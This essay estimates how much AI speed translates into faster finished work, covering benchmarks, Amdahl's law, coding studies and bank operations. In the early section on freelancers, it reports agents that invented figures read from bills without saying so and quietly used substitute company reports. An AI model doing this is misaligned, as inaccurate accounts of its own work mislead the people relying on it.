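A better way to compare people and models is to measure how long each takes to finish the same task:

speed ratio = the person's clock time ÷ the model's clock time, for work of the same quality

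Comparing how long a model and a person take to do the same task equally well accounts for both the model's needless tokens and the person's silent thinking, because each adds to the time taken. It also includes any time the model spends waiting for software, which is part of doing the task but not of thinking. It is hard to make sure that the two results are equally good.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They gave the same tasks to four AI agent systems, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus. On tasks that both freelancers and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two systems whose costs Wang and colleagues could estimate cost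 $0.94 and $2.39.

The agents' work was worse, though. One agent couldn't read the amounts on images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another couldn't read the company reports it was given and used different ones from the internet. Leaving out failed tasks removes the worst cases, but the remaining work still isn't equally good. For example, two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets too, while every agent's version worked only on laptops. At equal quality, the ratio would probably have been lower than 8.5. On the other hand, the freelancers could use AI tools, and the agents ran on models that are now more than a year old.

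Short questions give higher ratios. In *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency diagnoses, five models typically answered in 6.3 to 14 seconds and physicians in 360 seconds, so the models were 26 to 57 times as fast. These figures compare only response times, and the ratio means little when the model's diagnosis was worse than the physicians'.

Keeping quality high can remove most of AI's speed advantage. *Tendem* (2026), a paper by a platform that combines AI with human workers, compared the platform's service with freelancers on the same tasks. The service delivered better work but was only about twice as fast. It took a median of 16.5 hours, including the time to find a worker, while the freelancers took 35 hours. AI alone did some of the tasks quickly and cheaply, but many of its results didn't meet the requirements. The platform has an interest in this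 result, but Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between speed and quality.

### Task length is a different measure

A model's time horizon is easy to confuse with its speed because both involve human hours. In the best-known version, from the research organisation METR, a model with a time horizon of eight hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person eight hours. Its time horizon would be eight hours whether it finished that task in 20 minutes, a speed ratio of 24, or in 16 hours, a speed ratio of 0.5.

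How long a task takes a person doesn't always predict whether an agent will succeed at it, either. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test in which agents operate computer programs, sorts tasks by how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Longer tasks took agents more steps, but much of the difficulty came from seeing what was on the screen and responding to it.

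### Where people are faster

Agents have been slower than people at operating a screen. In *OSExpert*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 113 tasks in office, image-editing and data software. Human experts who had practised the tasks took an average of 11 to 48 seconds, depending on the type of task. Most existing agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long, and none succeeded on more than about 10% of the tasks of any type. These agents studied the screen and made a new plan after almost every click, and often kept trying until they ran out of steps.

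Liu and colleagues then let an agent explore each program in advance and save the procedures that worked. Its average time fell to between 27 and 44 seconds, close to the experts', and it succeeded on 25% to 37% of tasks. But most of the time saved came from giving up early on tasks it had failed to learn, so the average is a poor measure of how fast it finishes the others.

Extra steps also slow agents down. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found in *OSWorld-Human* that agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people do in a few minutes, and that even the best of 16 agents used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Later steps could also take three times as long as the first ones.

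Faster models would help here, up to a point. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a set of tasks on computers and phones, people needed an average of 201 seconds and 67.5 steps per task, or about 3 seconds per step. A model at 50 tokens per second can write only 150 tokens in that time, fewer than GPT-5 used for a single decision at low effort. At 750 tokens per second, a model could write 500 tokens for each step in 0.67 seconds. But an agent that took 4.3 times as many steps as necessary would still reason for 2.9 seconds per necessary step, about as long as a person takes for the whole step. The agents in these timings ran on models now about a year old or more, so current ones probably need fewer steps.

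In live conversation, voice models in mid-2025 took about 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to reply after the user stopped speaking, according to *Ultra Instinct*. People switch turns every 100 to 200 milliseconds, so the models were 2.5 to 10 times slower. The essay also reports that a leading text model took about 500 milliseconds to produce its first token. Generating the rest of the reply faster does not shorten that wait.

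## From faster thinking to faster finished work

Making a model think faster shortens only the part of a task that consists of thinking. The best-known version of this argument comes from computer design. In the 1960s, many engineers expected the next big gains in computing to come from connecting large numbers of processors to share the work. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, pointed out that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that these apparently had to run one after another. Engineers might halve that share on a machine built for a single purpose, but they were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even with unlimited processors, such a machine could therefore work only five to seven times as fast.

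Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the formula that grew out of it, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job in which one part speeds up and the rest doesn't. If a fraction *f* of the time speeds up by a factor *s*, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

The term 1 − *f* is the share of the original time that the speed-up doesn't affect. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *f*).

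| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling | A 40-hour job, with thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 20 hours |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 | 4 hours |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 | 26 minutes |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 | 4.8 minutes |

For a 40-hour job that is 90% thinking, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed saves only about another 20 minutes. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. Likewise, a thousandfold gain in thinking speed brings its full benefit only if the rest of the job gets faster too.

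### A timed test on professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 1,320 ordinary professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based each task on something they had produced in their own jobs, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

On 31 July 2026, Cerebras timed GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval tasks, once at its standard speed and once in Ultrafast mode. OpenAI puts Ultrafast at up to 14 times the standard speed for generating tokens, but in Cerebras's test it finished whole tasks only 5.6 times as fast, at the same quality. Amdahl's law then gives the share of the time that went on generating tokens:

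1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/14) = 5.6, so *f* ≈ 88%

The ceiling on the speed-up is about 8.7 times, so a model that generated tokens 1,000 times as fast as the standard service would finish these tasks only 8.6 times as fast. Both the 88% and the ceiling are calculations from OpenAI's figure of 14 and Cerebras's figure of 5.6, not numbers that Cerebras published.

On these numbers, a task that takes an hour at the standard speed would consist of 53 minutes of generating tokens and 7 minutes of everything else. Ultrafast cuts the 53 minutes to just under 4 but doesn't shorten the other 7. The task now takes nearly 11 minutes, and those 7 minutes make up almost two thirds of it.

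The result depends heavily on the figure of 14, which is a maximum. Cerebras (2026) later reported a speed-up of 6.9 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test on which the model does little except generate text. This suggests that in practice the model may have generated tokens well under 14 times as fast.

| Actual speed-up in generating tokens | Share of time spent on tokens | Ceiling for whole tasks |
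|---|---|---|
| 14 | 88% | 8.7 |
| 10 | 91% | 11.5 |
| 6.9 | 96% | 25 |

Cerebras sells the chips and ran the test itself, on what it calls a "quality-matched sample" of tasks. It used the model's medium reasoning setting, and a higher one would probably have raised both the share of time spent on tokens and the ceiling.

All these ceilings compare the model with itself at standard speed, not with a person. According to Snorkel AI, leading models in 2025 did GDPval tasks about 100 times as fast as experts, taking roughly 4 minutes instead of 7 hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol were also about 100 times as fast as an expert at its standard speed, Ultrafast would be about 560 times as fast, and the ceiling of 8.7 would correspond to about 870 times, which is close to a thousandfold. But the figure of 100 covers only the model's running time, not the time people spend supervising it, asking for changes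 and putting the result to use.

Checking alone could use up most of the gain. Experts who graded GDPval work took over an hour for each comparison between two or more deliverables. If checking one deliverable takes an hour, an expert who would otherwise spend seven hours on the task finishes it at most seven times as fast, even if the model answers instantly.

The model's work also has to be good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an arrangement in which the expert tries the model first and does the task themselves if the result isn't satisfactory. In 2025, the best model's work matched or beat the human expert's on 47.6% of tasks. If the expert accepted only that work, the average task would take 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours, which is 1.5 times as fast as working alone. If the expert could accept the model's work on 95% of tasks, the average would fall to 1.35 hours, or 5.2 times as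 fast. In this arrangement, making the model more reliable would save far more time than making it faster.

GDPval leaves out much of what slows down real jobs. Each task comes with all the necessary information, and none requires talking to other people or using a company's own software. Patwardhan and colleagues note that people at work often have to figure out what the task is.

### What fills the rest of the time

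In the Cerebras test, the remaining time was presumably spent on things like running code, opening files and waiting for networks. In other jobs, sources of delay would include slow databases, laboratory experiments, deliveries, colleagues in meetings, and waiting periods required by law.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei treats intelligence as one input among several. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and an organisation that is short of another input may likewise gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could limit the gains.

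The speed of the outside world is the limit that fits Amdahl's law most directly. Cells take time to grow, people take time to answer, and much existing software is slow. These delays add up when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a research project consists of 12 such experiments, each taking a month and followed by a month of analysis. Even a mind that did the analysis instantly would still need a year to finish the project, down from two.

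Human constraints include laws, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks some of these rules are inefficient or even harmful, and gives clinical trial requirements as an example of rules that are hard to change. Physical laws are the strictest limit, since signals can't travel faster than light and every computation that erases information uses some energy.

His other two limits, missing data and inherent complexity, restrict what anyone can find out as well as how long it takes. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under each other's gravity, small errors in the starting measurements grow. If the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Thinking a thousand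 times longer about the same measurements wouldn't extend the forecast even that far.

Still, Amodei thinks more intelligence would help substantially. Some delays that seem to come from waiting for experiments are actually due to missing ideas. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. In such cases, faster thinking can shorten more of the total time than the schedule of experiments would suggest.

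Amodei guesses that with many more talented researchers, discoveries of this importance could come at least ten times as often. He has in mind millions of AI systems, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even if the true figure were several times higher than ten, the rate of discovery would still increase far less than the amount of thinking.

### Evidence from software development

Software companies already use AI that writes code much faster than people do, and their systems record what happens to that code afterwards. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues usually review before merging them into the product.

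In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

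To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after adopting it, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and by about 46% in total at the level of use they had reached by April 2026. The rest of the increase happened for all developers at once, so we can't tell from the data whether AI caused it. AI therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

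Code review didn't keep up with code writing. Across the company, pull requests increased 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

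The company finished twice as many changes per developer, but the average time from starting a change to merging it got longer, so a customer waiting for a particular fix might have noticed no improvement. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took 22% longer than others of the same size by the same developer in the same month.

He and colleagues studied a single company with no limit on AI spending, and they regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. Developers also chose when to start using AI. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output. Developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller ones, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61.

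*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covered far more people and followed the work closer to its users. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately. They then compared how the two developers' output changed over 30 weeks.

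Developers using every generation of tools made 180% more commits (bundles of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions of a program). The figure for releases doesn't include any effect of fully autonomous agents, which couldn't publish releases themselves. But the two earlier types of tool also increased releases far less than lines of code.

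| Change in output | Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain reaches later stages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. At zero, code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. At one or above, unlimited code could produce unlimited output. The figures for autocomplete fit a value of about 0.25.

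With the fitted values, even an infinite supply of lines of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. Applying the same formula at all five steps from lines to releases limits the gain in releases to about 9%. A tool that only wrote lines a thousand times as fast would therefore increase releases by no more than that, as long as people put the same effort into each later stage as before.

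In practice, developers who spend less time typing can spend more on testing and release. The 9% also comes from a simple model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to one tool. Agents did better than the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines of code, probably because they also help with later stages.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who took up Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Busy periods might therefore explain part of the effect of AI, but not most of it. The estimates for releases are less certain. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero.

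Neither study changed how fast the models ran, so both measure the effect of people adopting AI rather than the effect of speeding up the same AI. They are still good evidence that work piles up at the stages people do.

### Rebuilding the work around fast minds

A company that simply added a fast mind to its existing routine would run into all these delays, but it could also change the routine. Amdahl acknowledged that computer designers had overcome one obstacle after another. Amodei expects something similar with AI. At first, other things would hold it up much of the time, but it would gradually find ways around them.

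The easiest delays to remove are in software, because most of today's tools were built for people, who don't notice a half-second pause. OpenAI has been reworking the software that connects its models to tools, partly to avoid repeating work. In the GDPval example, halving the 7 minutes of other work would raise the ceiling on the overall speed-up from 8.7 times to about 17. But even with thinking at 1,000 times the standard speed, the whole task would run 500 times faster only if those 7 minutes shrank to 4 seconds, so everything other than generating tokens would need to run about 100 times as fast.

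Checking is harder to speed up, because people check work when they don't fully trust whoever did it. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of its reviewing to AI and later let AI approve some changes automatically. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging but a crude test, because faulty code can stay in a product for years before anyone notices. An AI checker may also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

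So far, using AI to review code has created some new work for people, who check the AI's reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, found that 89% of developers verified whether the comments that AI left on pull requests were valid. Only 13% to 23% let AI write review comments on its own. The results didn't support the idea that AI review removes the extra load that AI-written code creates. But heavy workloads may have led developers to try AI review, so the results don't show that it fails to help.

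Organisations can also move people to wherever work piles up. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises making development teams smaller and putting more staff on merging, releasing and maintaining software. That could raise throughput considerably, but a reviewer still needs as long as before to read each change.

Experiments run on a computer can speed up along with the computer. Researchers at OpenAI often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning. The company expects Ultrafast to let them run several rounds in a working day. A simulation can replace an experiment on living things or materials only where scientists already understand the process well enough to trust the result. Amodei also suggests that AI could shorten experiments by developing methods that use cells in a dish where researchers now need live animals.

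Where simulation doesn't work, researchers can save time by using more materials to run tests in parallel. Suppose a project needs ten one-day tests in a row, and each result determines which of two tests comes next. Instead of taking ten days, a laboratory could run all 1,023 tests that might be needed on the first day. A fast mind could plan them all in advance, but somebody would have to pay for about a hundred times as much laboratory work.

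### Doing more in the same time

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) objected that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a bigger problem on it, such as a more detailed simulation, that takes about as long as the old one did.

Gustafson worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which had a machine with 1,024 processors. In three of its physics programs, 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. For problems of a fixed size, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to between about 110 and 200. When the researchers enlarged the problems to suit the machine, it ran them 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast as one processor would have.

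If *f* is now the share of time that the fast mind spends thinking, Gustafson's law gives the amount of work it completes in that time, compared with a mind at ordinary speed:

work completed = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*

An engineer might have a week to design a bridge and spend half of it waiting for soil tests. By Amdahl's law, a mind 1,000 times as fast would deliver the same design in about half a week. By Gustafson's law, it could use the whole week and examine 1,000 times as many designs in the half it spends thinking, doing about 500 times as much work overall.

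Whether this counts as a 500-fold gain depends on what the extra designs are worth. The best of 10,000 designs is probably better than the best of ten, but nobody would pay a thousand times as much for the bridge. If a patient needs a diagnosis today, Amdahl's law is the relevant one, because a more thorough answer next week would come too late.

In Gustafson's case, the slow part also stayed the same size, because loading a program takes about as long for a large simulation as for a small one. In an office, the slow part often grows with the work. At the software company He and colleagues studied, somebody had to review every additional pull request.

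Users' attention may not grow either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may have been worse, or people may not have found them yet.

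### The waits that remain

Many delays in ordinary work happen only because people are busy, asleep or slow to pass things on. A request sits in an inbox over the weekend, or a team postpones a decision until its next meeting. If AI systems do the work on both sides of a handover, nearly all of this waiting can disappear.

Physical processes are harder to speed up. Concrete has to harden, and goods have to reach their destination. Engineers might develop a mix that sets in half the time, or build a factory closer to the customer, but most such steps can't be made a thousand times faster.

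Some tasks are designed to let a set amount of time pass. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years can't finish in less than five years. Doctors could use an early sign, such as a blood test result, to predict survival, but they would first need evidence from long trials that the sign is reliable. A legal notice period gives people time to find out about a plan and object to it. A legislature could shorten it, but then fewer people would have a real chance to respond.

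Human decisions fall in between, because organisations can choose how many of them to keep. A manager who reads a 5,000-word report before approving it needs about 21 minutes at 240 words per minute. If the report would take a person 40 hours to write, that reading alone limits the overall speed-up to about 116 times. Even if the writing took no time, a thousandfold speed-up would leave everyone involved a combined total of at most 2.4 minutes, enough to read fewer than 600 words.

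## A bank's operations at a thousand times the pace

A bank's operations staff do the work behind its accounts and loans, such as tracing lost payments, checking customers' identities and preparing loan files. Nearly all of this work is handling information, so fast digital minds could in principle do most of it. But ordinary software already does the most repetitive parts, and many of the other steps take days because the bank is waiting for somebody else.

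### What the work consists of

Payments are the most automated part. When a customer sends money, software checks the balance, routes the payment and updates the accounts without anyone thinking about it. The bank then reconciles its records, which means comparing two sets, such as its own ledger and a payment network's statement, to check that they agree. Software matches most of the entries and staff investigate the rest. Perhaps a customer paid two invoices with one transfer, or left out the reference number. Working that out might take five minutes of thought and a day of waiting for the other bank to reply.

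Banks also have to know who their customers are and watch for money laundering. Software compares names with sanctions lists and flags unusual transactions. An analyst then decides whether the John Smith on the list is the John Smith with the account, and whether a sudden large deposit came from selling a house. If the analyst can't tell from the bank's records, they have to ask the customer for documents and wait.

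Loan processing involves more judgement. Software fetches credit scores and calculates repayments, but staff read the accounts, assess the borrower's income and check that the file meets the bank's conditions. They wait for payslips, property valuations and signatures, often several times for the same file.

In customer service, most of the waiting is done by customers queuing for a free member of staff. Extra speed would greatly shorten these queues, because a fast mind could take hundreds of calls at once, though each call would still last as long as the customer needs to explain the problem.

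| Work | Already automatic | Thinking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and reconciliation | Routing payments, matching most records | Explaining the records that don't match | Replies from other banks, opening hours of settlement systems |
| Identity and money-laundering checks | Screening names, flagging transactions | Deciding which warnings are real | Customers' documents, replies from the authorities |
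| Loan processing | Credit scores, repayment calculations | Assessing income, accounts and risk | Documents, valuations, signatures, legal waiting periods |
| Customer service | Balances, transfers, blocking a card | Disputes and unusual requests | Queues, customers' replies |

### An invented loan file

Suppose a loan file needs 10 hours of staff time and 240 hours (ten days) of waiting for documents, a valuation and signatures. These figures are invented for illustration. If the work and the waiting never overlap, the customer gets an answer after 250 hours.

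| | At human pace | At 1,000 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time per file | 10 hours | 36 seconds |
| Waiting per file | 240 hours | 240 hours |
| Time until the customer has the loan | 250 hours | 240 hours and 36 seconds |
| Files per worker in a 2,000-hour year | 200 | 200,000 |

Thinking takes up only 4% of the customer's wait, so by Amdahl's law, a thousandfold speed-up in thinking shortens the wait by 4%. The bank's capacity still grows a thousandfold, because the worker can start other files while one is waiting.

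A worker with that much capacity would have thousands of files open at once. The average number of open files equals the number that arrive per hour multiplied by the average hours each stays open. At 200 files a year, a person has about six open. At 200,000 a year, 23 arrive every hour, day and night, and the fast worker has about 5,500 open. Software can easily keep track of them, but the people the worker depends on may not keep up. A valuer who inspects four properties a day can do about 1,000 a year, so the bank would need 200 valuers to supply this one worker.

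To help the customer, the bank has to shorten the 240 hours. Suppose the documents take four days, the valuation four and the signatures two. If the bank orders the valuation on the first day instead of waiting for the documents, the total wait falls from ten days to six. That saves 96 hours, nearly ten times as much as speeding up the staff time a thousandfold, and people could do it at their ordinary speed. Banks have a reason to wait for the documents, because ordering early would mean paying for valuations on some applications that they then reject.

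A fast digital mind can also save time by catching problems while the customer is still paying attention. If someone uploads last year's payslip by mistake, a human clerk might tell them two days later. A fast mind could tell them before they close the page.

The customer could have an AI agent deal with the bank and supply most of the documents within seconds. But the bank would then have to confirm that the agent acts for the customer. In June 2026, two industry leaders told a conference that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

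### When money can move

Once the bank approves the loan, it has to pay out the money. Banks pay each other large sums through their accounts at the central bank, in a step called settlement. In the United States they use the Fedwire Funds Service, where the average payment in 2024 was $5.4 million and the median about $18,000 (Federal Reserve, 2025). The British equivalent, CHAPS, carries about £400 billion a day, including the payments that complete property purchases, according to the trade body UK Finance.

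Neither system is open at weekends, although both central banks want to change this. The Federal Reserve decided in 2025 to add a sixth day to Fedwire's week in 2028 or 2029. The Bank of England has confirmed that the CHAPS day will start earlier from September 2027. Its consultation paper *Extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026) proposes opening on Sundays and some bank holidays in 2029 at the earliest, and lengthening the day to 22 hours in 2031 at the earliest.

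| System | Opening hours | Hours open per week | Longest closure in a normal week |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAPS, now | 06:00 to 18:00, Monday to Friday | 60 | 60 hours |
| CHAPS, from September 2027 | 01:30 to 18:00, Monday to Friday | 82.5 | 55.5 hours |
| CHAPS, proposed for 2029 or later | 01:30 to 18:00, Sunday to Friday | 99 | 31.5 hours |
| CHAPS, proposed for 2031 or later | 22 hours a day, Sunday to Friday | 132 | About 26 hours |
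| Fedwire, now | 21:00 the evening before to 19:00, Monday to Friday | 110 | 50 hours |
| Fedwire, from 2028 or 2029 | 22 hours a day, Sunday to Friday | 132 | About 26 hours |

The lengths of the closures follow from the opening hours, and the two figures of about 26 hours assume that every day starts at the same time. If a mind running at 1,000 times human speed misses Fedwire's close on a Friday evening, it has to wait 50 hours for Fedwire to reopen. In that time it could do 50,000 hours of thinking, or 25 working years.

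Customers can already send smaller sums at any hour through instant payment services, but banks still need the central bank's system behind them. Some instant services require a bank to set money aside before the weekend, because it can't top up its account until settlement reopens. Other networks settle only the net amount each bank owes or is owed, and they can do this only when the central bank's system is open. American cheque clearing houses and a private network for payroll and bill payments work this way, using a service that currently closes at 18:30, half an hour before Fedwire. A batch of payments that isn't ready by then waits until the evening reopening or, on a Friday, until Sunday night.

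Faster computers wouldn't remove these gaps, because computers don't cause them. The Bank of England renewed its settlement system in April 2025, and it can already run almost around the clock. Banks can use it to move money between their own accounts for 19 hours a day, seven days a week. The longer hours require staff, changes to other systems, and a source of cash at odd hours.

When the Federal Reserve asked for comments on opening every day of the year, it received 145 letters. Most large banks and technology firms that replied were in favour, but most small and mid-sized banks were opposed, mainly because of staffing, operational changes and competition from larger banks. Digital minds could reduce the staffing problem by monitoring Sunday payments without overtime.

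A bank that is short of cash on a Sunday can't borrow from closed markets, however fast it works. PYMNTS's *Real-Time Payments Are Changing the Economics of Corporate Liquidity* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve survey that found this mismatch between round-the-clock payments and the limited hours of the markets banks rely on. The Federal Reserve also acknowledged that longer payment hours could worsen weekend withdrawals from troubled banks, and it is considering whether to lend to banks on more days. Closing the payment system for the weekend gives a failing bank and its regulators two days to find a solution. That pause would be more valuable if fast digital minds moved their clients' deposits at the first bad news.

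The euro area has similar plans. The ECB's *Outcome of the public consultation on the extension of T2 operating hours* proposes processing large payments nearly 24 hours a day, five days a week, with another consultation due around the end of 2026. Under all these plans, large payments would still stop for at least a day each weekend into the 2030s, unless the central banks decide to go further.

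### Waiting periods and deadlines

Consumer protection law also imposes waits. Under Regulation Z, the US rule on what lenders must tell borrowers, a mortgage lender must send an estimate of the loan's costs at least seven business days before closing. Every day except Sundays and federal holidays counts as a business day, so a lender who sends the estimate on a Monday can normally close no earlier than Tuesday of the following week. The borrower must also receive the final figures at least three business days before closing. Borrowers can waive these periods only in a genuine financial emergency.

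If the invented file were an American mortgage, the legal minimum would therefore be eight days, so the bank couldn't cut its ten days to six by ordering the valuation early. For many refinancings, the homeowner then has three more business days to cancel, and the lender normally can't pay out until those days have passed. These periods give people time to read the terms and change their minds.

Other rules set deadlines but let a bank act as early as the first day, which gives a fast mind an advantage. Under Regulation B, a US lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A US bank generally has 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to report it, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

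However, faster reporting moves the delay to the authorities. In Britain, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead with a transaction. The agency has seven working days to answer, and if it refuses, the bank normally can't proceed for a further 31 days. If banks' digital minds investigated a thousand times as many transactions and sent even ten times as many requests, the agency would need faster minds too.

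### What banks have measured

Banks are still in the early stages of using AI agents. A June 2026 survey by the consultancy KPMG found that 51% of banks were piloting them, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). Goldman Sachs is developing agents with Anthropic for accounting, vetting clients and opening their accounts.

The most detailed figures come from First Internet Bank of Indiana, which has $6 billion in assets and a single office. They appear in a case study by Bretton AI, whose software the bank uses. Before the bank lends to a small business under a government-backed scheme, an analyst has to investigate the applicant. This used to take 8 to 10 hours and now takes less than one. The software collects company records, news reports, sanctions matches and signs of fraud into one report, and the analyst concentrates on the risky parts and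 makes the decision.

The case study reports a saving of 87%, which doesn't quite fit, since 87% off an eight-hour review leaves 62 minutes. Either way, analysts complete these reviews roughly eight to ten times as fast. Across four kinds of review, including fraud cases and periodic checks on existing customers, the bank estimates that it saves 24,300 hours a year, about the annual hours of 12 full-time employees. When the manager of the lending team asked whether to cut staff, the chief executive, David Becker, replied, "No, I want you to do twice as much business."

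Running Bretton's software a thousand times faster would probably save little more time, because the analyst's work presumably takes up most of what remains. The case study doesn't report how much sooner borrowers get their money. It says the software helped the bank do well in its latest regulatory examination, but gives no error rates from before and after the bank adopted it.

ConnectOne Bank in New Jersey has reported a smaller gain. The bank says an AI agent from the software company nCino cut the time staff spend on document tasks by 60% over three months (Lucy, 2026, *How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work*). That makes those tasks 2.5 times as fast.

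Two other banks report that customers get an answer sooner. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) describes an agent at TD, a Canadian-American bank, that gathers missing documents and verifies the data in mortgage applications. The invented file takes only 10 hours of staff time, so a 15-hour saving there would have to include some of the waiting.

Customers Bank in Pennsylvania cut the elapsed time much further. Its commercial loans typically take 30 to 60 days to close. In a pilot with AI tools that engineers and bankers designed together, it closed some in seven days, or 4 to 9 times as fast, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). Unless its staff used to spend weeks of solid work on each loan, the bank must have removed a lot of waiting as well as speeding up the thinking, as in the example of the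 valuation ordered early. But PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) describes these as "select" loans, and a bank choosing loans for a pilot would naturally pick simple ones with cooperative borrowers.

| Bank | What it measured | Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Internet Bank | Staff time for one kind of compliance review | 8–10 hours to under 1 hour | About 8 to 10 times |
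| ConnectOne Bank | Staff time on document tasks | Down 60% | 2.5 times |
| TD | Time to a mortgage decision | Down 15 hours | Depends on the starting time |
| Customers Bank | Elapsed time for selected commercial loans | 30–60 days to 7 days | 4 to 9 times |

The consultancy McKinsey gives lower numbers, which cover whole workflows rather than single tasks. Its *Agentic AI will shake up banking, shrinking global profit pools* reports that early uses of agents reduced manual work by 30% to 50%, so the same staff could handle 1.4 to 2 times as much. The largest gains in the table come from single tasks or selected cases, as one would expect.

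All these figures warrant caution. They come mostly from the banks themselves or from companies that sell to them, and banks whose pilots failed have little reason to announce it. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), a feature in the trade publication Risk.net, points to the lack of a clear definition of AI adoption and of any way to measure the return on it, and recommends treating banks' claims with scepticism. Without an agreed definition, one bank can count a chatbot that summarises emails as an agent while another counts only software that completes a case by itself. The hours saved are also hard to convert into money, since a bank gains nothing if its staff spend them on something less useful.

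Weak financial returns don't show that the tools don't work. A widely reported MIT study found that 95% of businesses got no return from generative AI, but it looked only at financial results over six months, a limitation Mousavizadeh and Ayles criticise in *What people miss about AI and ROI*. They expect banks to wait years for a return, because banks are still learning what systems and controls they need.

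Those controls also limit the speed-up. Even the banks that have introduced agents, such as BNY and Capital One, keep people involved at every step, according to Evident's *Why agentic is so hard*. Bank executives told Evident they worry about criminals hijacking agents that have access to clients' money. They also find it harder to see where an agent went wrong as its tasks get more complex, which would be awkward to explain to a regulator. One executive had trouble connecting agents to their bank's old mainframe computers.

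### How reliably agents follow a bank's procedures

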